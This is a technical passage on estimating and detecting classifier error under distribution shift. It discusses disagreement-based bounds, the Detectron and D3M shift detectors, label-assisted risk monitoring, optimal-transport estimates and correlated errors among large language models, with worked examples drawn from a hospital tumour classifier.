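If the critic is unrestricted, we can choose its answer for each input $x$ separately. Disagreeing with *f* on $x$ adds $p_T(x)$ to the discrepancy and subtracts $p_S(x)$, so the best critic disagrees wherever $r=p_S(x)/p_T(x)$ is below 1, meaning the input is more common in the target than in the source.

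The loss of Rosenfeld and Garg has a different threshold. Consider a critic on the point of switching from agreement to disagreement, which gives all *K* classes the same score. With natural logarithms in both losses, a small increase in the score of *f*'s class lowers the source loss at a rate of $r(K-1)/K$ and raises the target loss at a rate of 1/2. The two effects balance when

$$r=\frac{K}{2K-2}.$$

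This threshold is 1 for two classes but about 0.56 for ten. Suppose that, in a ten-class problem, one kind of image makes up 7% of the source and 10% of the target, so *r* is 0.7. Disagreeing with *f* on these images would raise the discrepancy by 3 points. But *r* is above the threshold, so the critic with the lowest loss agrees with *f*, and the bound is 3 points too low. An older loss, which Ginsberg and others designed to detect harmful shifts, has a threshold of 1/(*K* − 1), or 0.11 for ten classes, and can miss much more. Mishra and Liu's weighting deliberately lowers the threshold further.

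As a replacement, Marchant and colleagues propose

$$\ell = -\log(1-p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the critic's probability for *f*'s class. It mirrors the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_k$, and does not depend on how the critic divides the remaining probability. The combined loss for an input is lowest at $p_k=r/(1+r)$, which is below one half exactly when *r* is below 1.

They conclude that the new loss is consistent for any number of classes, but their argument holds only for two. With three classes, a probability below one half can still be the highest. If a kind of image makes up 9% of the source and 11% of the target, the loss is lowest when $p_k$ is 45%. A critic that gives the other two classes 27.5% each reaches this minimum but agrees with *f*, although disagreeing would add 2 percentage points to the discrepancy. A critic that puts the remaining 55% on one class has the same loss and disagrees.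 Minimizing the new loss can therefore produce the best critic but is not guaranteed to. The older losses rule that critic out in this case.

Marchant and colleagues repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model, and the new loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. Its bounds also failed less often for most values of δ. For small δ, however, the bounds from both losses failed more often than the theorem allows. Rosenfeld and Garg had not found this, but their check left out domain-adversarial models, which some of the 130 combinations include.

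A harder test used target images that an attacker had altered slightly to make the true error exceed the bound by as much as possible. The new loss found the largest discrepancy of the three losses in 87.5% of cases with no images altered, and in all cases with half of them altered. Even a better loss cannot make the bound reliable under such attacks, because Dis² assumes that nobody has chosen the target data to defeat *f*.

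The same change helped in shift detection, where an unusually high disagreement rate signals a harmful shift. On heart disease records with five levels of severity, the area under the ROC curve (1 for perfect detection, 0.5 for guessing) rose from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 target patients and from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20. A classifier with only two classes, such as one that detects tumours, would gain nothing, because the three losses are then equivalent.

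### Shift multiaccuracy

The bounds so far add a discrepancy to the source error of *f*. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, combines the two into one quantity for problems with two classes. The shift multiaccuracy error of *f* is

$$\mathrm{SMA}(f)=\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\left[\mathrm{dis}_T(f,h)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)\right].$$

This is also a search for a critic, but *h* now has to match the source labels instead of *f*'s predictions on the source. A small value means *f*'s disagreement with each candidate on the target is at most slightly larger than that candidate's source error. The definition uses only source labels and target inputs, and the hospital has both.

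Two inequalities connect it to the earlier bounds. Let $\mathrm{MA}(f)$, the ordinary multiaccuracy error, be the same maximum with source inputs in place of target inputs. The idea comes partly from research on algorithmic fairness. Then

$$\mathrm{SMA}(f)\le \mathrm{MA}(f)+\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\Delta(f,h),$$

$$\mathrm{err}_T(f)\le \mathrm{SMA}(f)+\lambda.$$

For the second inequality, let *h*\* again be the model that attains the joint error. The target error of *f* is at most $\mathrm{err}_T(h^*)+\mathrm{dis}_T(f,h^*)$, and by the definition of SMA, the disagreement is at most $\mathrm{err}_S(h^*)+\mathrm{SMA}(f)$. The source and target errors of *h*\* add up to λ, so the target error of *f* is at most $\mathrm{SMA}(f)+\lambda$.

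This bound can be tighter than the older one because it leaves out the source error. Suppose the best model in the class has a source error of 8%. If *f* is trained to match that error, the older bound on its target error is 8% plus the discrepancy plus λ. Known algorithms can instead train a predictor, which may have to be randomised, whose multiaccuracy error is close to zero. Its target error is then at most about the discrepancy plus λ.

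The second inequality holds for any *f*, so a hospital can apply it to a frozen classifier that it cannot retrain. By the triangle inequality, $\mathrm{SMA}(f)$ is at most the source error plus the largest discrepancy. Stavropoulos also proves that $\mathrm{SMA}(f)$ equals the largest possible value of $\mathrm{err}_T(f)-\lambda$ over all ways of labelling the target, so no smaller quantity computed from the same data would satisfy the inequality in every case. The work includes no experiments. Finding the worst *h* among neural networks would again require a smooth loss, which could miss the maximum.

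The main purpose of the new measure is to improve the definition of testable learning with distribution shift. In this framework, an algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and either returns a predictor or rejects the task. With high probability, it must return a predictor when source and target inputs have the same distribution, and any predictor it returns must meet an error limit. The usual limit is λ plus the lowest source error in the class plus a small ε. If there is no shift, λ is twice the lowest error, so the limit is three times the lowest error, plus ε. An algorithm could therefore return a predictor with 24% error when the best model has 8%, although the requirement in ordinary learning theory is an error close to 8%.

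Stavropoulos requires $\mathrm{SMA}(f)\le\varepsilon$ instead, which limits the target error to λ + ε. Without shift, a known procedure can turn an algorithm that meets this requirement into one whose error is close to the lowest possible, so testable learning is at least as hard as ordinary learning without assumptions about the labels. For linear classifiers on normally distributed inputs with *d* features, a broad family of algorithms that includes gradient descent needs a running time that grows at least like *d* to a power proportional to 1/ε. The definition also lets an algorithm reject any shift, including a harmless one.

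The joint error λ remains, and we can't infer it from the new measure. In the odd–even example, with classifiers that switch their answer at most once, $\mathrm{SMA}(f)$ is close to zero whether the even points have label 0 or label 1, but λ is zero in the first case and about 1 in the second.

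## Using disagreement to raise an alarm after deployment

A hospital that already uses the tumour classifier may only need to know whether the classifier has become worse, so that staff can stop using it and investigate. This is easier than estimating the exact error, because the disagreement rate only has to rise when the error rises, rather than equal it.

A test for changed inputs does not answer this question, because it also responds to harmless changes. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 degrees. Its accuracy was nearly the same at every angle they tested between −5 and 85 degrees, including angles missing from the training data. With enough images, a test for changed inputs would flag a batch of digits all rotated by 30 degrees, although the change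 is harmless.

Collecting more data makes this kind of false alarm more likely. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested two monitoring tools on a change from one image collection to another, and both generally detected the change more often when each test used more images. A hospital that collects many images could therefore get an alarm for a tiny change in brightness.

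Disagreement can be used to ignore harmless changes. Ginsberg and colleagues call a covariate shift harmful if some models that do well on the source disagree with each other more often on the target than on the source. In that case the source data are no longer enough to determine which answer is right. A shift that is harmful in this sense creates only a risk of error, because *f* may still be right on the inputs where the other models contradict it.

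### How Detectron works

Detectron, the test that Ginsberg and colleagues built on this idea, trains classifiers to disagree with *f* on a small batch of target inputs while still predicting the source labels correctly. This should be easier when the source data provide little information about the target inputs.

1. Copy *f* and train the copy on the labelled source data and the target batch together, with a loss that rewards correct labels on the source and disagreement with *f* on the target.
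2. Stop if accuracy on held-out source data falls by more than 5 points.
3. Remove the target inputs on which the copy contradicts *f*, and train another copy on the rest. Continue for up to five copies.
4. Record the share of the batch on which any copy contradicted *f*.
5. Do the same for 100 batches of held-out source inputs of the same size. Raise an alarm if the target's share is above the 95th percentile of the source shares.

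In a batch of *N* target inputs, each has a weight of 1/(*N* + 1). Contradicting *f* on the whole batch therefore counts for less than getting one more source label right. (The choice of disagreement loss also matters when there are more than two classes, as the previous section described.)

Detectron needs the comparison with source batches because it counts disagreements on the same inputs it trains on. A large network can eventually learn to contradict *f* on any small batch, shifted or not, so the rate means little by itself. Training on half the batch and counting on the other half would avoid this, but a batch of ten patients would leave only five to count. Ginsberg and colleagues instead suggest stopping training when disagreement on source batches is around 50%, so that the rate on shifted data can still be higher.

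### Setting the threshold

Suppose that the hospital runs Detectron on 100 batches of 20 held-out source patches and gets these invented counts.

| Patches contradicted, out of 20 | Number of source batches |
|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 38 |
| 5 | 24 |
| 6 | 18 |
| 7 | 10 |
| 8 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 |

When the source batches are sorted from fewest to most contradicted patches, the 95th has 8, so the threshold is 8 out of 20, or 40%. A new batch with 11 contradicted patches raises an alarm, and one with 8 does not. Only four source batches exceed the threshold, but ten would raise an alarm if ties counted, twice the intended rate. The treatment of ties matters because small batches allow few possible values.

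The false-alarm rate applies to each check. With a 5% rate, a hospital that tests one batch a day would get about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changed. The rate covers only batches from the source distribution, so it does not limit alarms caused by harmless shifts.

### How often Detectron detects a shift

Ginsberg and colleagues tested three shifts that clearly reduced their classifiers' performance. Accuracy fell from 87% on CIFAR-10 to 77% on the re-collected CIFAR-10.1, and from 93% to 81% on the tumour patches. The third task was to predict heart disease from nine measurements, such as age and blood pressure. The source patients came from Cleveland and Hungary, and the target patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The AUC of a classifier built from decision trees fell from 0.88 to 0.70.

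The table shows the percentage of 100 target batches that raised an alarm at a 5% false-alarm rate. The entropy version of Detectron averages the class probabilities of *f* and the trained copies, then tests whether these averages are more uncertain on the target. The ordinary ensemble consists of networks trained on source data with different seeds. The last column gives each row's best result among seven other tests, including the ordinary ensemble.

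| Data | Batch size | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | Best other test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 37 | 35 | 23 | 33 |
| | 20 | 54 | 56 | 40 | 52 |
| | 50 | 83 | 92 | 74 | 74 |
| Tumour patches | 10 | 97 | 97 | 10 | 42 |
| | 20 | 100 | 100 | 11 | 62 |
| | 50 | 96 | 100 | 13 | 89 |
| Heart disease | 10 | 24 | 45 | 2 | 15 |
| | 20 | 57 | 88 | 0 | 51 |
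| | 50 | 82 | 100 | 32 | 98 |

On the tumour data, Detectron almost always detected the shift with only ten patches from the new hospital, while an ordinary ensemble usually missed it even with 50. Training on the target batch helped. Detectron's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10.1, and on the heart data a classifier trained to tell source patients from target patients did as well as Detectron at about 40 patients.

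Detectron also needed fewer inputs than Projection Norm, the method that compares retrained parameters. On batches of 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, Projection Norm detected the shift 39% of the time, and needed about 500 images to detect it nearly every time.

All three shifts in the table were harmful, so these results cannot show whether Detectron also raises alarms for harmless ones. The rotated-digit experiment does not show this either, because it measured the network's accuracy and not Detectron's alarms.

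The alarm's reliability also depends on the type of model. If the true boundary between two classes is curved but *f* and its copies can only learn straight boundaries, the copies may be unable to disagree with *f* even on a harmful shift. Very flexible models, by contrast, can disagree just outside the source data and raise an alarm for a small change.

### D3M: monitoring without the training data

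Detectron trains new models and needs the labelled source data for every check. A hospital may not have those data, or may have only a small computer next to the scanner. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), a three-stage method designed for this situation.

- **Train.** Build *f* with a Bayesian last layer. For each input, this layer gives a normal distribution over the class scores instead of a single set of scores. *f* predicts the class with the highest average probability.
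- **Calibrate.** Take a batch of held-out source inputs. For each input, draw scores from its distribution, turn them into class probabilities and draw a class at random from these. The drawn classes for the whole batch represent the predictions of one plausible alternative model. Repeat this 5,000 times and record the highest disagreement rate with *f*. Do the same for 1,000 batches.
- **Deploy.** Compute the highest disagreement rate for a new batch in the same way. Raise an alarm if it reaches the chosen percentile of the source values.

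Only the first two stages use source data. Monitoring then takes one pass through the network and some random draws, with no training.

The random draws make D3M much closer to a confidence test than its description suggests. Before drawing a class, D3M divides the scores by a temperature, which was 1 for every dataset except the tumour patches. At that temperature, the probability that a drawn class differs from *f*'s prediction is

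$$P(\text{drawn class} \ne \hat y_f(x)) = 1-c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is *f*'s confidence. D3M draws separately for each input, so the disagreement rate is on average exactly the average-confidence estimate from the first section. If *f* is 90% confident on each of 20 inputs, a typical draw changes two predictions and the highest of 5,000 draws changes about 8. At 80% confidence, the highest changes about 11. D3M can therefore detect a fall in confidence, but it will miss a shift that makes *f* confidently wrong.

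Nguyen and colleagues added the random draws because the alternative models differ only in their last layer and would otherwise mostly agree with *f*.

### What the guarantees cover

The theory concerns an idealised version that searches all models whose source error is within a set limit for the one that disagrees most with *f*. The theory assumes that there are two classes and that each input's correct label does not change. Nguyen and colleagues call a shift deteriorating if at least one model within that limit disagrees with *f* more often on the target than on the source.

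If the shift does not degrade the model's performance, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the number of training examples grows. This guarantee is stronger than Detectron's calibration because it also holds when the inputs have changed.

The idealised test detects a deteriorating shift with high probability if it has enough target inputs and the *largest* disagreement with *f* is higher on the target than on the source. The number of inputs it needs depends on how far the largest rise in disagreement exceeds twice *f*'s source error. With a source error of 3%, a rise of 16 points requires about four times as many inputs as a rise of 26 points.

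Without that condition, detection fails however large the batch is. Suppose *f*'s error rises from 5% on the source to 9% on the target. Another model may also have a source error of 5% but make its mistakes on different inputs, so it disagrees with *f* on 10% of the source. If no permitted model disagrees with *f* on more than 9% of the target, the test compares 9% with 10% and raises no alarm. This is less likely when *f* is more accurate, because permitted models can then disagree with it on less of the source.

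In this theory, as under Ginsberg and colleagues' definition, a shift can count as deteriorating even when *f*'s error has not changed. An early version of the paper states that deterioration and a rise in error coincide if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε bounds the source error and κ bounds how much the probability of any event can differ between source and target. But disagreement is itself such an event, so its rate can rise by at most κ, and no real shift can meet the condition.

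The practical version departs further from the theory. In the final version of the paper, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M also samples models outside the permitted set, so the guarantees hold only approximately.

### D3M's results and their noise

The next table gives the percentage of target batches that raised an alarm, as the mean and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Data | 10 inputs | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
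|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40 ± 10 | 45 ± 10 | 74 ± 12 | 91 ± 11 | 99 ± 1 |
| Tumour patches | 89 ± 20 | 93 ± 5 | 99 ± 2 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |
| Heart disease | 38 ± 19 | 25 ± 28 | 69 ± 33 | 93 ± 10 | 99 ± 1 |

D3M detected nearly every shifted batch of 200 inputs, but its results varied widely between runs when it had only 20 or 50 heart patients. Nguyen and colleagues admit that D3M is noisier than competing methods and sensitive to its settings, and they suspect that the sampling is the cause.

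Several choices make the figures look better than a hospital should expect. D3M ran at a 10% false-alarm level, but the Detectron figures in the same comparison match those that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on further source data, and repeated the experiment until they had ten such runs. A hospital could apply that check itself. But Nguyen and colleagues also chose the settings that detected harmful shifts most often, which a hospital could do only if it already had examples of such shifts.

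The most realistic test used data on more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals from GEMINI, a collection of Canadian hospital records. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on earlier admissions to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then tested it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The model's performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. This is direct evidence of how D3M behaves under a harmless shift. Detectron's main tests did not include such evidence.

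They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and replaced a growing share of the test patients with people over 85. The model's performance fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives. Both tests used old records, so they do not show how staff would respond to alarms on a ward.

### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm does not give the size of the error. In the threshold example, Detectron disagreed with *f* on about a quarter of the source patches, although *f* was wrong on only 3% of them. The 55% disagreement rate on the new batch is no better as an estimate of *f*'s error.

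The alarm does not identify its cause either. New patients and a broken data pipeline can trigger the same alarm but need different responses. Leest and colleagues address this by reproducing both kinds of change on labelled source data, which also lets them estimate how much performance a repair would recover.

Neither method can detect concept shift, for the reason given in the first section. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) lists the same limitation for disagreement between models trained on the same biased data.

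An alarm also doesn't settle what the hospital should do. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, and Detectron quickly raised an alarm on photographs of other people. They warn that hospitals could use such alarms to justify withholding a useful model from some patients, when it would be better to collect more varied training data.

### Adding a few labels

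A small labelled sample can answer some of these questions, and disagreement can make it go further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, label a few current inputs by hand and use a second model to label many more. When the loss is the error rate, the simplest form of their estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}} = \mathrm{dis}_U + (\mathrm{err}_L-\mathrm{dis}_L),$$

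where *U* marks the unlabelled inputs and *L* the labelled ones. The bracket measures how far disagreement is from error, which is the difference that the second section could calculate only with labels. If the two models disagree on 24% of 1,000 unlabelled patches, and *f* is wrong on 31 of 100 labelled patches and disagrees with *g* on 25 of them, the estimate is 24 + 31 − 25 = 30%.

The estimate is right on average whatever the second model does, but a good second model makes it more precise. With 100 labels and a true error of 30%, the labels alone give a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Adding the model *g* from the second section, which corrected most of *f*'s mistakes, reduces this to 3.9. Adding the worse model *g′* instead, whose disagreement rate equalled the error only by coincidence, raises it to 6.2. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply both disagreement terms by a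 weight learned from earlier inputs. The weight falls towards zero when the second model is uninformative.

The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the source error by more than a set tolerance. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so frequent checks do not cause more false alarms than planned. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including changes in the correct labels. But it requires the labelled inputs to be a random sample of current inputs, so labelling only the cases that worried a doctor would not work.

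In one test, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor, which uses both labels and disagreement, raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the labels did so at about step 800. Adding disagreement was therefore a modest gain, since the monitor needed about 40 fewer labels out of 800. The label-free monitor of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during the test.

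The alarm comes sooner when the second model is better. Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered questions. Its error passed the limit at step 280, but the alarm came at step 509 on average when a weak model supplied the extra labels, and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did. Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment, because the early, accurate predictions offset the later mistakes.

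## How reliable the estimates are across kinds of shift

Most of the accuracy figures for these methods come from the people who invented them, and other researchers often get worse results. For example, when Lee, Woo and colleagues re-ran the self-training ensemble with matched features on digits, its estimates were off by five times as much as in its inventors' tests. Neutral comparisons are rare because nearly everyone who compares the methods is also proposing one. Their figures for other people's methods are still informative, especially when several of them get similar results.

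Seed disagreement, in which *g* is trained on the source data with a new random seed, has been tested in this way most often. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, used it as a baseline on eleven datasets. Garg and colleagues had already used it as a baseline when they tested ATC, and Li and colleagues later did so when they tested FRAP, the method that borrows predictions from CLIP. The table shows how far seed disagreement was from the true error on average, in percentage points. Nonliving-26 is structured like Living-17 and has 26 broad categories of objects.

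| Kind of shift | Target data | Garg and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | CIFAR-10 | 6.55 | 8.84 | 8.62 |
| Corruption | CIFAR-100 | 9.85 | 11.36 | 16.94 |
| Corruption | ImageNet | 6.32 | 6.54 | 7.73 |
| New data source | ImageNet, re-collected or sketched | 6.23 | 5.62 | 6.27 |
| New data source | Satellite images (FMoW) | 5.74 | – | 6.04 |
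| New data source | Tumour patches (Camelyon17) | – | 5.19 | – |
| New data source | Amazon reviews | 17.87 | 17.04 | – |
| Subpopulations | Nonliving-26, familiar subtypes | 16.63 | 12.77 | 12.63 |
| Subpopulations | Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.56 | 23.37 | 21.65 |

The three groups used different networks and training schedules, but they agree that new subtypes are much harder than most corruptions.

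### Where the second model falls short

For a disagreement estimate to be accurate, *g* should agree with *f* where *f* is right and disagree where *f* is wrong. Corruption mainly breaks the second condition. Noise and blur remove details that both networks rely on, so they often make the same mistake and the estimate is too low. Training on the target data can help a lot, because the correct labels and their frequencies haven't changed.

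New subtypes break the second condition more severely. If a subtype is absent from the source data, a new seed gives *g* no additional information about it. An adapted model would have to infer the subtype's category from unlabelled pictures. Nobody knows how well that works for error estimation, because the main tests of proxy risk, self-training ensembles and SF-DAP did not include new subtypes. Projection Norm has been tested on them. Li and colleagues converted its distance into an error estimate, which was off by 12 to 17 points on new subtypes and by 6 to 8 on familiar ones.

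The estimates vary in reliability when the data come from a new source. Among the eight methods that Lu and colleagues compared, seed disagreement was the most accurate on the tumour patches but by far the least accurate on the Amazon reviews, where average confidence was off by less than 3 points. The review classifiers all started from the same pretrained language model, and Saxena and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from shared weights can agree too often. That would explain the poor result on the reviews, but neither group tested this.

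### Drift in the predicted class frequencies

Lu and colleagues found a warning sign that many of these failures share. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patches from a new hospital contain tumour, but a darker stain leads *f* to predict tumour for 800. Then *f* must have mislabelled at least 300 healthy patches. In general, the target error is at least as large as the difference between the predicted and true class frequencies,

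$$\mathrm{drift}(f) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left|P_T(\hat y = k) - P_T(y = k)\right|,$$

which is 30% here. They call this quantity pseudo-label shift.

The same example shows why disagreement can miss errors under drift. If the stain also leads *g* to predict tumour for 800 patches, each model mislabels at least 300 of the 500 healthy ones. Both models must then mislabel at least 100 of the same patches, so disagreement misses errors on at least 10% of all patches. If both models predict tumour for 900 patches, the share is at least 30%.

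On corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, Lu and colleagues plotted the estimation error of seed disagreement against the drift and found a strong correlation, though they do not give a coefficient. The estimation error of average confidence also correlated with the drift.

Computing the drift requires the true class frequencies, which a hospital without labels does not have. Their remedy, confidence optimal transport (COT), assumes that the target has the same class frequencies as the source. It gives every target input a label, so that each class gets its source share and the labels fit *f*'s probabilities as well as possible. If input $x_i$ gets label $k_i$, the estimate is

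$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}} = \min_{k_1,\dots,k_n} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - f_{k_i}(x_i)\right).$$

Suppose half the source patches contain tumour, and *f* gives four target patches tumour probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. It predicts tumour for all four, and average confidence gives an estimated error of 16%. COT has to label two of them healthy to match the source, and it picks the last two because their tumour probabilities are lowest. The gaps between the four labels and *f*'s probabilities are 0.05, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.70, which average to an estimated error of 41%. If the source and target class frequencies are the same, the true error is at least 50%.

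The COT estimate is never lower than the one from average confidence, which solves the same problem without fixing the class frequencies. When the assumption holds, the COT estimate is also at least half the drift. To match the source frequencies, COT must assign a class other than *f*'s prediction to a share of inputs at least as large as the drift. Each of these inputs adds at least 0.5 to the total that COT averages over all inputs, because *f* gives at most half its probability to any class it did not predict.

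A variant, COTT, sets a threshold on source data as ATC does, then counts the inputs whose cost exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.4, the estimate for the four patches would be 50%. The next table compares mean absolute errors from the tests by Lu and colleagues. In CivilComments, a classifier sorts online comments into toxic and non-toxic.

| Target data | Seed disagreement | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
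| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 8.84 | 3.37 | 2.17 | 1.70 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 11.36 | 6.63 | 2.09 | 2.59 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 23.37 | 16.56 | 17.80 | 10.46 |
| Tumour patches | 5.19 | 7.73 | 7.27 | 5.71 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.04 | 1.54 | 2.43 | 2.01 |
| CivilComments | 8.70 | 2.30 | 1.23 | 4.68 |

COT needs no second model. It takes about ten seconds to find the best labels for 10,000 inputs, but the time grows with the cube of the number of inputs, so Lu and colleagues split larger sets into batches.

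They also re-ran Projection Norm on corrupted images. Its average R squared was 0.880 on CIFAR-10 and 0.868 on CIFAR-100, lower than the 0.935 and 0.972 its inventors had reported. COT reached 0.994 on both datasets.

Later evidence supports the use of class frequencies. Deng and colleagues compared 12 scores that need only the outputs of *f* on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of bird photographs. A score that measures only how far the predicted class frequencies are from equal had an average R squared of 0.935, compared with 0.863 for average confidence. COT reached 0.971. The nuclear norm, which Deng and colleagues had proposed themselves, did best at 0.984. It is the sum of the singular values of the table of class probabilities, and is large when the predictions are both confident and spread over many classes.

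The nuclear norm also ranked classifiers on the tumour patches much better than confidence did, with a rank correlation of 0.772, compared with 0.111 for ATC. But Deng and colleagues left out every disagreement and retraining method, partly because many need several models, so it is unclear whether retraining would improve on a score that takes one pass through *f*.

### When the labels change too

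Label shift undermines any method that, like COTT, assumes the class frequencies are the same in source and target. On CivilComments, where they differ, COTT overestimated the error. Lu and colleagues also created mild label shifts by randomly varying the class frequencies of the target sets. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, COTT's average estimation error rose from 1.70 to 4.00 points but remained lower than that of seed disagreement, which barely changed, from 8.84 to 8.47.

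When the second model is trained to match source and target features, label shift violates the first condition and raises the error estimate, although other mistakes offset this on the wildlife images. Projection Norm also tends to overestimate error under label shift.

Deng and colleagues tested stronger class imbalances by removing images from some ImageNet classes. Scores based only on the spread of the predicted classes became nearly useless. The nuclear norm and COT remained reliable as long as the rarest class had at least 40% as many images as the most common one, and average confidence remained reliable at every level tested. Tumours are rare in cancer screening, so the ratio there would be well below 40%.

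Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) show in *Entropic Projection Alignment* how much harder estimation becomes when inputs and labels shift together. They used tables of personal data, such as income and health records. Their method reweights the labelled source records as little as needed to make the distributions of each feature and of *f*'s predictions match the target's. In one group of tests they shifted only the inputs, and in another they also raised the share of positive labels from 20% in the source to 50% in the target.

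When only the inputs shifted and the model's error rose by 11 to 21 points, the method's estimates were off by 0.9 points on average. When the labels shifted too, they were off by 3.4 points for a similar rise in error. Estimates based on weights from a classifier that distinguishes source from target data were off by 2.6 points in the first case and 9.8 in the second. The tests did not include disagreement methods.

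Amoukou and colleagues warn that under concept shift, no reweighting method can be accurate if the source and target labels are incompatible. Retraining does not solve this problem. Suppose a stricter diagnostic rule changes the correct label of 8% of the patches from tumour to healthy, and *f* labels all of these patches tumour. The error of *f* rises from 3% to 11%, but its disagreement with *g* stays the same, so an estimate that was right under the old rule is now 8 points too low. If the new rule had agreed with *f* more often than the old rule did, the estimate would be too high.

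### Using an outside model as the second model

A second model trained differently may not make the same mistakes as *f*. Li and colleagues tested the simplest version of this idea by treating CLIP's predictions as the correct labels, so the estimated error is the disagreement rate between *f* and CLIP. The table compares the mean absolute error of this estimate with that of other methods from the same study. FRAP averages the probabilities of *f* and CLIP and then applies a threshold.

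| Target data | Seed disagreement | Projection Norm | COTT | Disagreement with CLIP | FRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17, new subtypes | 18.38 | 16.91 | 7.75 | 1.82 | 5.37 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 21.65 | 12.01 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 6.66 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 7.73 | 4.98 | 2.14 | 7.08 | 4.76 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 6.04 | 22.24 | 8.76 | 40.86 | 3.42 |
| Digits | 25.05 | 14.77 | 13.81 | 24.98 | 12.42 |
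| All 18 combinations | 14.87 | 10.46 | 6.72 | 10.32 | 6.53 |

On the new subtypes in the table, plain disagreement with CLIP was within 2 points of the true error, while disagreement with a model retrained from a new seed was off by about 20. On two similar datasets, Entity-13 and Entity-30, disagreement with CLIP was off by 5.2 and 3.2 points, and seed disagreement by 18.0 and 15.5. The subtypes were new only to *f*, since CLIP had trained on a huge variety of captioned images. These results are good evidence that seed disagreement fails there because the retrained model repeats *f*'s mistakes, not because of the idea of counting disagreements.

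On satellite images, CLIP is poor at identifying what a building is used for, so it disagrees with *f* on many images that *f* classifies correctly. The first condition fails, and the estimate is presumably far too high. A hospital would need to know whether CLIP classifies lymph-node slides well, and it could check this only on its source data.

FRAP avoids the worst of these failures, but much of its accuracy seems to come from its threshold. Without the threshold, its average error was 10.04 points. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, the average error rose only from 6.53 to 8.10 points, slightly below ATC's 8.45. With random predictions, FRAP's score depends mainly on the confidence of *f*, so it works much like ATC.

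Its calibration step does not always help either. SigLIP, another general image model, gave an average error of 7.32 points when its confidence was calibrated to match that of *f*, but 5.65 with its standard scaling. The 5.65 was the lowest average in the study, but a user without target labels could not have known which version to choose.

FRAP needs no retraining, only one pass of the general model over the target images. Li and colleagues argue that it takes less computation than COTT when there are many classes, but they give no running times. They did not compare FRAP with proxy risk, self-training ensembles, agreement-on-the-line, SF-DAP or Dis², so it is unclear from the study whether FRAP is better than the strongest disagreement methods.

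### Shared mistakes in large language models

An outside model helps only if it makes different mistakes from *f*. Large language models have often trained on much of the same text, and several studies have measured how often they make the same mistakes.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) introduces a measure that is easy to relate to disagreement. It takes all the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and computes the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Call this share *w*. In all the remaining cases the models disagree, so on questions with one right answer

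$$\mathrm{dis}(f,g) = (1-w)\,P(\text{at least one is wrong}).$$

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, *w* ranged from 0.021 to 0.465 across four example pairs of models. If at least one model in a pair is wrong on 40% of the questions, the two models disagree on 39% of all questions at the lowest *w* and 21% at the highest. Disagreement would therefore miss almost none of the questions with an error for the best pair and nearly half for the worst.

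In the most extreme pair in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, both models were wrong on about 22% of all questions and gave the same answer on nearly every one of these. Using one model to check the other would miss about 22 percentage points of error. In another pair, a Llama model that handles images and a related text-only one gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Further training for a new purpose had apparently left many of the old mistakes in place, which makes it less likely that a little retraining would remove them.

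That study covered 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, and found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. A better second model could therefore make fewer new mistakes without making the repeated ones easier to find. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly concludes, from models that failed together on legal questions, that reliability has to come from better individual models or from grounding their answers in sources, not from consensus.

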